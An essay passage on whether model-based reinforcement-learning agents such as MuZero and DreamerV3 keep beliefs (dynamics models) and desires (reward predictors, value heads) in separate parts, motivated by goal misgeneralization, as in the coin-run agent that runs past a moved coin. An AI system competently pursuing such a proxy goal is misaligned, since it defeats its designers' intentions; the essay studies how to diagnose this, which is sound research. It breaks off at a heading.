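# Reading world models and value heads separately in model-based agents

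## Belief, desire and the parts of a model-based agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Some agents, including Google DeepMind's MuZero and the Dreamer family, have one learned part that predicts how the world will change and other parts that predict reward and long-run value. This design resembles a division between belief and desire. If the division is real, an observer could inspect an agent that has failed and find out which of the two went wrong.

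An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows why that would be useful. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it usually went past the coin to the right-hand end.

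Two explanations fit the agent's behaviour. In the first, the agent wants the coin but mistakenly believes it is where coins have always been. In the second, the agent has no desire for the coin and only learned to head for the right-hand end, where the coin happened to be. Langosco and colleagues favour the second explanation, though they also suggest in their introduction that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new place, which sounds more like the first.

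Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, sort failures in unfamiliar situations into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently, for example by falling into a pit or getting stuck against a wall. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. An outside observer could not tell whether the agent that skips the coin has the wrong goal, as it appears to, or wants the coin and firmly but falsely believes that it is at the far end, because the agent would run there just as competently in either case.

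### States, rewards, policies and values

The agent's situation at a given moment is a state, s, and the things it can do there are its actions, a. Each action produces a reward r(s, a) and moves the environment to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

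G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a coin worth 1 that the agent will pick up five steps from now adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the return. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from starting there and following that policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, give the standard equation for the best attainable value, the Bellman equation:

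V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Both r and p appear on the right-hand side, so a change in either can change the value.

Rawat and Rust call a method model-free if it needs no explicit specification or knowledge of p. A model-free agent can learn which actions lead to reward without predicting the next state. The coin agent was model-free. Its network had outputs for policy and value, and no part of it was designed to predict what would happen next. A model-based agent uses p, or an approximation to it, to work out the consequences of actions. A chess program can get the moves and their results from the rules of the game, but MuZero and Dreamer have to learn their approximation from experience.

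### Belief and desire

Philosophers commonly separate belief from desire by direction of fit. In the standard example, from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list, which, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective amends. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

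The image is hard to make precise. Michael Smith proposed, roughly, that belief and desire differ in how they respond to contrary appearances. Someone who believes that a door is shut, and then seems to see it open, tends to lose the belief. Someone who wants the door shut tends to go on wanting it, and is disposed to shut it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that such an account is either wrong about some cases or circular. An experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, so the belief survives a contrary appearance. If the account instead requires the driver to accept the appearance as true, it uses belief to define belief. The account also gets some desires wrong, since a fair-weather fan stops wanting the team to win as soon as it starts losing.

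As a working definition, a belief is a state whose function is to match how the world is, and which is in error when the two differ. A desire is a state whose function is to select actions that bring the world to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a family of theories close to this, on which desires have the function of producing actions even if they sometimes fail to. Sobel and Copp would object, since they think accounts based on how beliefs and desires ought to behave run into the same circularity. Still, engineers can draw on a written record of what each part of the network was trained to do, which philosophers of human minds lack.

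### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Because this definition includes belief, an observer who sees only actions has to infer beliefs and desires together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of what an animal wants, so an observer can use its actions to infer its beliefs. There is no such list of drives for language models, the systems the paper considers. The coin agent has a known training reward, but the question is whether it pursues that reward.

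In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. False beliefs count as part of the planner. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy.

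Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out silly ones like that planner, because the silly explanations are among the simplest. One is an agent with no preferences that follows a fixed habit. Another is an agent whose only reward is for doing exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the agent has the opposite desires and systematically acts against them.

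Assuming that the agent is rational given its beliefs reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a world with |S| states and |A| actions. The discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about transitions come to 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| numbers, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1). With ten states and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and 10 known quantities.

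Even an observer who knows the agent's beliefs and its discount factor cannot pin down the reward. Take any function h of the state and form a second reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The two reward functions lead to the same policy under the dynamics p, but they can lead to different behaviour under other dynamics. The moved coin is a similar case, because explanations that fit the training levels equally well predict different behaviour once the levels change.

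Anyone who infers beliefs or desires from behaviour must therefore assume something about the other. Economists often assume that people's beliefs about transitions are correct and solve for their preferences. With a failing agent, that assumption would rule out false beliefs about transitions as the cause in advance. Others assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work in which researchers could recover professional tennis servers' beliefs about the effects of their serves because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) likewise traces people's suboptimal control of a system to false beliefs about how the system moves. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead infers goals, recovering one reward function from two modelled humans who share goals but choose differently because their beliefs differ.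 This works if people choose as the paper's model of choice describes.

Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's rewards become identifiable up to a constant if one can observe it in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. That result does not apply when the observer has no idea how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in this case, even observing the agent in many environments may do nothing to narrow down its rewards.

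Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization share the limit, because they too work from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path in a new environment. The path comes either from a process that optimises some reward function or from a "device", a policy with no aim. If the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The agent must act optimally for the training objective in every training situation, but in new situations it must act optimally for some other objective and do very badly on the intended one. They also prove that when the same policies are best for both objectives throughout training, a training method that does not favour one capable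 agent over another may produce one that fails in this way. Elsewhere in their framework they distinguish the agent's own model of the world from the true one, but their definition of goal misgeneralization refers only to policies.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores an agent on a suspected proxy goal as well as the intended one, to rule out incompetence. In one task, a mouse needs keys to open chests, and at most three chests are within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably giving too much weight to collecting them. This is good evidence against incompetence, but it doesn't show whether the mouse values keys in themselves or wrongly expects more chests.

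### The case for reading the parts separately

Ngo and colleagues give the clearest reason to look inside a model-based agent, using the example of one that plans with two learned parts. A transition model, or dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reward model, or reward predictor, estimates the reward at each predicted state. The agent uses the first to forecast the results of a course of action and the second to score them. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, since the agent would make fewer bad forecasts. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

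Suppose the coin is back in the level, but the reward predictor gives its high score to the right-hand end and the dynamics model is bad at predicting pits, so the agent often dies on the way. If we then train the dynamics model until it predicts every jump correctly, the agent will reach the far wall every time, but it will still run past the coin. An observer who counted only coins would see hardly any change and might conclude that the extra training had done nothing. Reading the two parts separately would show that the dynamics model had been fixed and that the reward predictor still needed work. This matters more if the wrong goal is harmful, because the obvious remedy for a failing agent is to improve its predictions, which would make it better at pursuing that goal.

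PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, is an agent of this kind. It encodes its situation in a latent state, a vector of numbers that it infers from past observations and actions. It then generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, totals the predicted rewards and refines the sequences before acting. Ngo and colleagues write that the contents of PlaNet's reward model would qualify as goals if PlaNet has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but that it is unclear which representations it learned. They intend their analysis to cover agents that evaluate plans with a learned value function (a value head) too, and they accept that a model-free network might hold goals implicitly, without a part labelled as containing them.

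The two kinds of failure also don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets to themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. An overoptimistic estimate is a false belief. It makes the agent less capable and also more likely to choose a bad target, so correcting it reduces both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. The argument from the biased reward model still holds, but only for agents whose reward model is at fault, and that still has to be established.

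None of these works supplies a standard for when such a reading would succeed, so the yardstick here is home-made. It has three conditions.

1. Each kind of content sits in its own part. This can fail even in nature. A honeybee's dance both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a bee which follows it forms a single inner representation that does both jobs.

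2. An observer can interpret each part without the others. A reward predictor that works on latent states takes in numbers with no meaning on their face. If those numbers make sense only together with one particular dynamics model, nobody can read the reward predictor by itself, however cleanly the diagram separates the two.

3. What the observer reads there drives the agent's actions. A probe, a small predictor that researchers train afterwards on a network's internal states, might recover the coin's position perfectly from a latent state while the policy makes no use of that information. The probe would then have shown that the position is in the network, and left unexplained why the agent ran past the coin. Smith and colleagues would press the point further. On their view a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, and a system may fit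 such a description well without any easily accessible internal representation to match.

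## What MuZero and Dreamer learn, and from which signals

The loss functions used to train MuZero and Dreamer show what each part learned to do. A loss function measures how far a network's outputs are from their targets. Training computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. A loss can change only the parts that its gradient reaches. To judge what a part such as the reward predictor might represent, we need to know the part's target and which other losses have altered the latent state it reads.

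### MuZero's model and its training

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe an agent that plays board games and Atari video games without access to the rules. It consists of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰, where superscripts count imagined steps. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. In chess, it is the last 100 positions, because a shorter history would not be enough to predict draws correctly. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns the next latent state and the immediate reward, so it is both the dynamics model and the reward predictor. The prediction function f gives a policy, pᵏ, and a value, vᵏ,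 for each latent state. Applying g repeatedly produces a latent rollout, which lets the agent follow a line of play for several moves without making them.

Training replays stretches of past games. From some moment t, h encodes the observations and g runs forward for K = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares the outputs at every step with what happened in the game:

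Loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(yₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The target comes first in each pair. For the reward, the target is u, the reward that the game actually gave. For the policy, it is π, the distribution over actions that the agent's search recommended at that point. The last term discourages large weights. The value target, y, is more complicated:

yₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿwₜ₊ₙ

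In Atari, n is 10, so the target adds up ten real rewards and then w, the value that the search gave to the situation ten steps later. The search uses the value head, so the value head learns partly from its own earlier estimates. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, w keeps 97% of its weight after ten steps, so when rewards are rare, most of the target is the agent's own estimate.

In board games, by contrast, the value target is the final result (−1, 0 or 1). Because no rewards arrive before the end, Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss. A chess-playing MuZero therefore has a reward output that was never trained against a target. Anyone looking there for the agent's desires would be reading noise, and whatever the network has learned about winning would have to be in its value and policy outputs.

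MuZero's loss has no term that compares a latent state with an observation, or with the latent state that h would compute from the next observation. Training changes h and g in whatever way improves the predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The design is an early case of value equivalence, which requires only that a model give the right values for the policies and value functions it will be used with.

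One result is that MuZero can lack an explicit record of basic facts. Its predecessor AlphaZero had a simulator with the rules of the game, which supplied the legal moves and stopped the search when the game was over. MuZero gets the list of legal moves only for the actual position on the board, not for later positions in the search. It can also search past checkmate, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. MuZero has no output showing whether it represents a game as finished, so an observer might have to infer this from a value that has stopped changing.

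### How MuZero chooses an action

At every move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of possible continuations one branch at a time. The root of the tree is s⁰. Each pass, or simulation, starts there and moves down the tree, picking at each latent state the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · C · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking action a in state s, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(s, a), the policy prior, is the probability that the policy output gives to the action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. C is about 1.25 and rises slowly as the search gets longer.

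Suppose the search has tried going left twice and going right eight times. Left has the higher average value, 0.5 against 0.4, but the policy prior gives left a probability of 0.1 and right 0.9. The formula scores left at about 0.63 and right at about 0.80, so the next simulation goes right again. If right's average value stays lower, its growing visit count will eventually bring its score below left's, but until then the prior directs the search towards the action that looks worse.

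When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried, g computes the new latent state and the reward, and f computes the policy and value there. The search then totals what it found along the path:

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

For a two-step path with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, a value of 4 at the end, and γ = 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 3.24 = 4.14. The reward predictor contributes 0.9 and the value head contributes 3.24. The search averages this total into Q for the first action, and does the same for each later action on the path, counting only the rewards that follow it. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in board games, the agent samples its action from a distribution based on how often the search tried each one at the root. This distribution is also the target π for the policy.

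All of MuZero's learned parts therefore contribute to every decision, but in different ways. An action can collect many visits because the model and the value head rate it highly, or because the policy prior already favoured it. If a MuZero agent ran past a moved coin, the reward predictor might have scored the coin correctly while the search spent too few of its 50 simulations on turning back. Atari offers up to 18 actions at each step, so 50 simulations cover few of the possible action sequences unless a prior narrows the choice.

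How much search helps depends on the game. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy output alone, and that its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, longer searches helped much more, and the learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times as long as those used in training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Search did substantially better than the policy prior in all three, but they point out that the improvement may come from the value head as well as the learned model. Better play with search is therefore weak evidence that the dynamics model itself is good.

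### DreamerV3's world model

DreamerV3 is the third version of Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, including the search for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It has a world model, a critic and an actor, which train at the same time. The world model is a recurrent state-space model, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and it has six parts:

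- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the value on the left is drawn at random from the distribution on the right. Here hₜ is a memory vector, unrelated to MuZero's function h. The encoder combines it with the current observation, xₜ, to produce zₜ, and the pair (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. When there is no observation, as in a latent rollout, the dynamics predictor predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together make up the dynamics model. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode continues, an output MuZero lacks, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the observation.

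The decoder lets people see what the model predicts. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five frames of an unseen video and the actions that followed, then decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames into pictures. MuZero has no comparable output.

The world model minimises a weighted sum of three losses, L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep:

L_pred = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

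L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the decoder and the two other predictors, given the latent state, assign high probability to the real observation, reward and continuation flag. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The other two losses use it to compare the distribution the encoder produces from the observation with the one the dynamics predictor produces from memory. The stop-gradient operator, sg, marks the side of the comparison that training holds fixed.

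The dynamics loss, L_dyn, moves the expectation towards the encoding. The representation loss, L_rep, moves the encoding towards the expectation, so the encoder learns to describe situations in a form that is easy to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, so most of the adjustment is to the expectation. Without some restraint, the two losses could produce an encoding that is perfectly predictable but contains no information. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by switching both losses off whenever the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, so that the prediction loss can add detail to the latent state.

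Dreamer's world model includes a reward predictor. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first version of Dreamer, already listed the reward predictor as one of three components of the latent dynamics. This follows an older convention in reinforcement learning, in which a model of the environment consists of its transitions and its rewards, because the environment returns both when the agent acts. The convention doesn't establish whether a reward predictor encodes beliefs or desires, so an observer who took everything in Dreamer's "world model" to be belief would be deciding that question by the label alone.

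The name "belief" for hₜ in PyTorch's documentation page *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* could lead to a similar mistake. It refers to only the memory half of the latent state, and what the agent has just seen enters through zₜ.

The reward predictor also depends heavily on facts about the world. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft task in which the agent earns 1 point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log, but only the first time it obtains that item in an episode. To predict the reward for picking up a log, the predictor needs a latent state that records whether the agent has already had one. If it predicts a reward for a second log, the error might be in the predictor's scoring or in the latent state's record.

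### DreamerV3's critic and actor

The actor and the critic learn mainly from imagined experience. Starting from latent states that the encoder computed from past episodes, the actor picks actions and the dynamics model predicts where they lead, up to a horizon of 16 steps. The reward predictor and the continue predictor supply rewards and continuation flags along the way. The critic learns to predict the return from each latent state, and its target is

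Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

where v is the critic's own estimate and R at the end of the rollout is just v. With λ set to 0.95, the target relies mostly on the predicted rewards within the rollout and on the critic's estimate at its end. MuZero's value target, by contrast, begins with rewards that the game really paid.

DreamerV3 has a partial safeguard against rewards that exist only in imagination. Its critic also trains on recorded episodes with their real rewards, at a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined episodes. Hafner and colleagues added this to improve value predictions in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

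The actor's loss is

Loss = −Σₜ { sg[ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) ] · log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H[π(· | sₜ)] }

The update depends mainly on Rₜ − vₜ, the return that followed an imagined action minus the return the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 2, a return of 2.6 makes the action more likely, and a return of 1.5 makes it less likely. S is the spread between low and high returns, and dividing by it keeps updates similar in size across tasks. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the actor spreads its choices over more actions. The entropy term has a small weight, η (0.0003), and keeps the actor exploring.

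A mistake in the reward predictor can therefore spread to the critic and the actor. Suppose DreamerV3 trained on the original coin levels and its reward predictor learned to respond to the end wall instead of the coin. The critic would learn high values for places near the wall, and the actor would learn to run there. The real rewards in the recorded episodes would not correct this, because the wall and the coin always appear together in those levels.

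In the opposite direction, values have a more limited influence on the latent state. In the first Dreamer, the world model stayed fixed while the actor and critic learned, so their losses could not alter it. DreamerV3 still starts imagined rollouts from states that are cut off from the encoder's gradient. But according to PyTorch's documentation, in the code maintained by Dreamer's developers, the critic's loss on recorded episodes can pass its gradient back into the latent state. This is consistent with one of Hafner and colleagues' tests, which blocks the gradients of reward and value prediction from shaping the representation. A DreamerV3 latent state may therefore carry some information learned for the critic as well as for the decoder.

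### Two further designs: TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

DreamerV3 learns from both observation reconstruction and rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compares it with TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards but not reconstruction, and LeWorldModel, which uses neither.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built their agent for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks in the mid-2020s. It has an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value head and a policy. For each step of a short rollout, the first four minimise

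‖z′ − sg(enc(s′))‖² + CE(r̂, r) + CE(q̂, q)

The first term compares the predicted latent state, z′, with the encoder's output for the observation that followed. The other two use cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between distributions, to compare predicted rewards with real ones and predicted values with their targets. The value target, q, is the real reward plus the discounted estimate that a slowly updated copy of the value head gives for the next latent state. MuZero lacks the first term, which ties each predicted latent state to a later observation. The latent state only has to contain what the encoder kept from that observation.

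The policy learns to choose actions to which the value head assigns high values, and its gradient updates only the policy. TD-MPC2 uses the policy mainly to suggest plans. Like PlaNet, the agent evaluates and refines many short action sequences in latent space, but some of its sequences come from the policy. It also adds the discounted value at the end of a sequence to the predicted rewards, the same kind of sum as in MuZero's search. It carries out only the first action before planning again.

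Hansen and colleagues also trained one large agent on 80 tasks. It tells the tasks apart using a learned vector for each one, which all five parts of the agent take as input. The dynamics model should hold only facts about movement, but this vector also gives it information about the goal, so its predictions can depend on the task.

LeWorldModel is the extreme case in the other direction. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train only an encoder and a predictor of the next latent state, on recordings of observations and actions that contain no rewards. The loss is

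‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z)

The first term alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the prediction is always right. SIGReg prevents this collapse by pushing the overall distribution of latent states toward a bell shape that is equally wide in every direction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that reward and value prediction also help prevent collapse in reward-trained agents. An engineer who wanted to keep reward out of TD-MPC2's latent state would therefore need another way to help prevent collapse.

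Planning happens after training, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. A user supplies an image of the desired outcome, for example a block in its target position, and the encoder turns it into a latent state. The agent then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final latent state is as close as possible to that one. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again.

This is the cleanest separation of the four, because the goal is an image supplied from outside and the world model is trained without reward. The encoder still affects what counts as reaching the goal, because the agent measures distance in the encoder's coordinates. If the encoder barely represented the block's angle, a crooked block would count as almost in place, and the agent would appear indifferent to angles.

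### The parts side by side

The table covers all four agents. In it, "world-model losses" means DreamerV3's prediction, dynamics and representation losses, and "replay critic loss" means the critic's loss on recorded episodes.

| Agent and part | Training target | Losses that change the latent state it reads | In use when the agent picks an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuZero:** representation function | None of its own | Reads observations; reward, value and policy losses change its output | Yes |
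| Dynamics function, next latent state | None of its own | Reward, value and policy | Yes, in the search |
| Dynamics function, reward | Real reward (no target in board games) | Reward, value and policy | Yes, in the search |
| Value head | Real rewards plus search value; final result in board games | Reward, value and policy | Yes, in the search |
| Policy | The search's distribution over actions | Reward, value and policy | Yes, as the prior |
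| **DreamerV3:** encoder | None of its own, but its output should be predictable | Reads observations and memory; world-model losses and replay critic loss change its output | Yes |
| Sequence model | The encoder's next output, jointly with the dynamics predictor | World-model losses, replay critic loss | Yes, as memory |
| Dynamics predictor | The encoder's next output | World-model losses, replay critic loss | No |
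| Reward predictor | Real reward | World-model losses, replay critic loss | No |
| Continue predictor | Whether the episode goes on | World-model losses, replay critic loss | No |
| Decoder | The observation | World-model losses, replay critic loss | No |
| Critic | Imagined returns, and returns on recorded episodes | World-model losses, replay critic loss | No |
| Actor | No fixed target; favours actions that beat the critic's estimate | World-model losses, replay critic loss | Yes |
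| **TD-MPC2:** encoder | None of its own | Reads observations; latent-prediction, reward and value losses change its output | Yes |
| Dynamics model | The encoder's next output | Latent prediction, reward and value | Yes, in planning |
| Reward predictor | Real reward | Latent prediction, reward and value | Yes, in planning |
| Value head | Real reward plus estimated value of the next state | Latent prediction, reward and value | Yes, at the end of each plan |
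| Policy | No fixed target; favours actions that the value head rates highly | Latent prediction, reward and value | Yes, to suggest plans |
| **LeWorldModel:** encoder | None of its own, but its output should be predictable | Reads observations; latent-prediction loss and SIGReg change its output | Yes |
| Predictor | The encoder's next output | Latent prediction and SIGReg | Yes, in planning |
| Distance to the goal image | None; a user adds it after training | Latent prediction and SIGReg | Yes, in planning |

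MuZero is the only one of the four in which the policy's loss changes the latent state. The policy's target comes from the search, so the latent state learns to represent whatever helps predict the agent's own choices. A probe that recovers some fact from the latent state may therefore be detecting something that only correlates with what the agent was about to do.

The agents also differ in which components they use to choose an action, as the last column shows. MuZero uses its model, reward predictor and value head at each decision, though in board games it has no trained reward predictor. DreamerV3 samples its action from the actor without lookahead. The encoder and sequence model still supply the latent state, so if they fail to register a coin, the actor cannot respond to it. The reward predictor and critic shaped the actor during training but are not used to choose the action.

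If an engineer replaced a trained MuZero's value head with one that rated different positions highly, the next search would produce different averages, and the agent could change its move at once. Replacing DreamerV3's critic would not change the agent's behaviour until further training carried the new values into the actor. By the standard that a reading must concern something that drives the agent's actions, MuZero's value head qualifies directly, while DreamerV3's critic qualifies only through its past influence on the actor, and only to the extent that the actor learned from it.

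The actor and the critic can also diverge in a new situation, because they are separate networks and each extrapolates in its own way. If someone moved the coin, DreamerV3's reward predictor might respond to it in its new place while the actor kept running to the right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that policy and value networks may compensate for a poor dynamics model by holding predictive information of their own. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network, so it can do well only if its latent rollouts are accurate.

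An observer can look for a gap of this kind in DreamerV3 because the parts it doesn't use for acting are still available. Starting from the latent state in which the actor ran past the coin, the observer can use the dynamics model to roll out both running on and turning back, then score the results with the reward predictor and critic. If turning back scores higher, the actor has departed from the values that trained it. If running on scores higher, the actor's choice agrees with those values, and the fault could be in the latent state, the predicted transitions or the scores.

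## Whether reward predictors and value heads hold beliefs or desires

If an agent fails because its reward predictor gives the end wall a high score, the predictor might contain a false belief about where reward comes from or a desire for the wall. An observer can't tell which from the training record, because engineers train a reward predictor to match the world, like a belief, and then use it to rank possible futures, like a desire.

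### The case for belief

If MuZero's reward predictor predicts a reward of 1 for touching the wall and the game gives 0, training changes the predictor, much as Anscombe's detective corrects the list. The reward predictor therefore holds beliefs about rewards, by the working definition.

If the reward predictor holds beliefs, the desire has to be somewhere else, most obviously in the planner. PlaNet's planner ranks action sequences by their predicted total reward, whatever the rewards are for. On this reading, the agent has one fixed desire, for reward, and all its particular aims follow from beliefs about where reward is. Goal misgeneralization is then a false belief in cases where, for example, the agent runs past a moved coin because its reward predictor scores the wall highly.

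People's values may sometimes work like this too. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats feelings of reward as evidence about what a person values. In its example, a diner feels disgust at escamoles, a dish of insects, and at first lowers their estimate of how much they value the dish. But the diner knows that putting any insect in their mouth would cause the same automatic aversion, so the disgust is weak evidence, and they partly reverse the change. Reasoning about facts follows the same pattern, since wet grass is weaker evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on. If estimates of value respond to evidence in this way, they behave like beliefs.

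A reward predictor is cruder than the diner because its training loss doesn't depend on what caused the reward. If a faulty sensor gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent touched the wall, the loss would train the predictor to output 1 there. Its beliefs, if it has any, are about the reward signal, not about some deeper value behind it.

The belief reading is harder to maintain after training. If an engineer installs a trained robot in a house where no program calculates rewards, the reward predictor no longer has a reward to match. It is then unclear what would make its output false, yet the planner still uses that output to choose actions. One reply is that the predictor estimates what the training reward would have been. In the moved coin case, that reward is well defined, because the rule that rewarded coins also applies in the new level. The reply is weaker if the training rewards were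 a person's ratings, since there may be no fact about how that person would have rated a situation they never saw.

### The case for desire

When the agent acts, the reward predictor's scores affect which outcomes the planner steers towards. Ngo and colleagues had this role in mind when they wrote that the contents of PlaNet's reward model could qualify as goals.

Beliefs and desires both affect actions, so changing either the dynamics model or the reward predictor will change the agent's behavior, but in different ways. Suppose an agent stands between a coin and a wall. If we alter the dynamics model so that it predicts a fall on the usual route to the coin, the planner looks for another route to the coin. If we instead alter the reward predictor so that the wall scores 1 and the coin scores 0, the planner uses the same forecasts to reach the wall. The planner also doesn't try to make its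 forecasts come true. It avoids a jump if the forecast is that the jump will end in a pit, whereas a high score for the coin leads it to get the coin.

A better objection is that a score doesn't motivate an agent by itself. A planner that looked for the lowest total would avoid outcomes with high scores, so perhaps the desire belongs to the planner. But a general desire for reward explains very little. Two agents with identical planners and dynamics models might head for different places, one for the coin and the other for the wall, and only the difference in their reward predictors would explain why.

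Philosophers have a similar dispute about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. As Carruthers (2023) describes it, evaluativists think valence represents how good or bad something is, while imperativists think it is more like a command. The first view would put a reward score close to belief and the second close to desire.

DreamerV3 complicates the case that reward predictors hold desires, because its actor chooses actions without using the predictor. The predictor's scores explain how the agent acquired its aims, but they no longer affect how it acts.

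### States that both describe and direct

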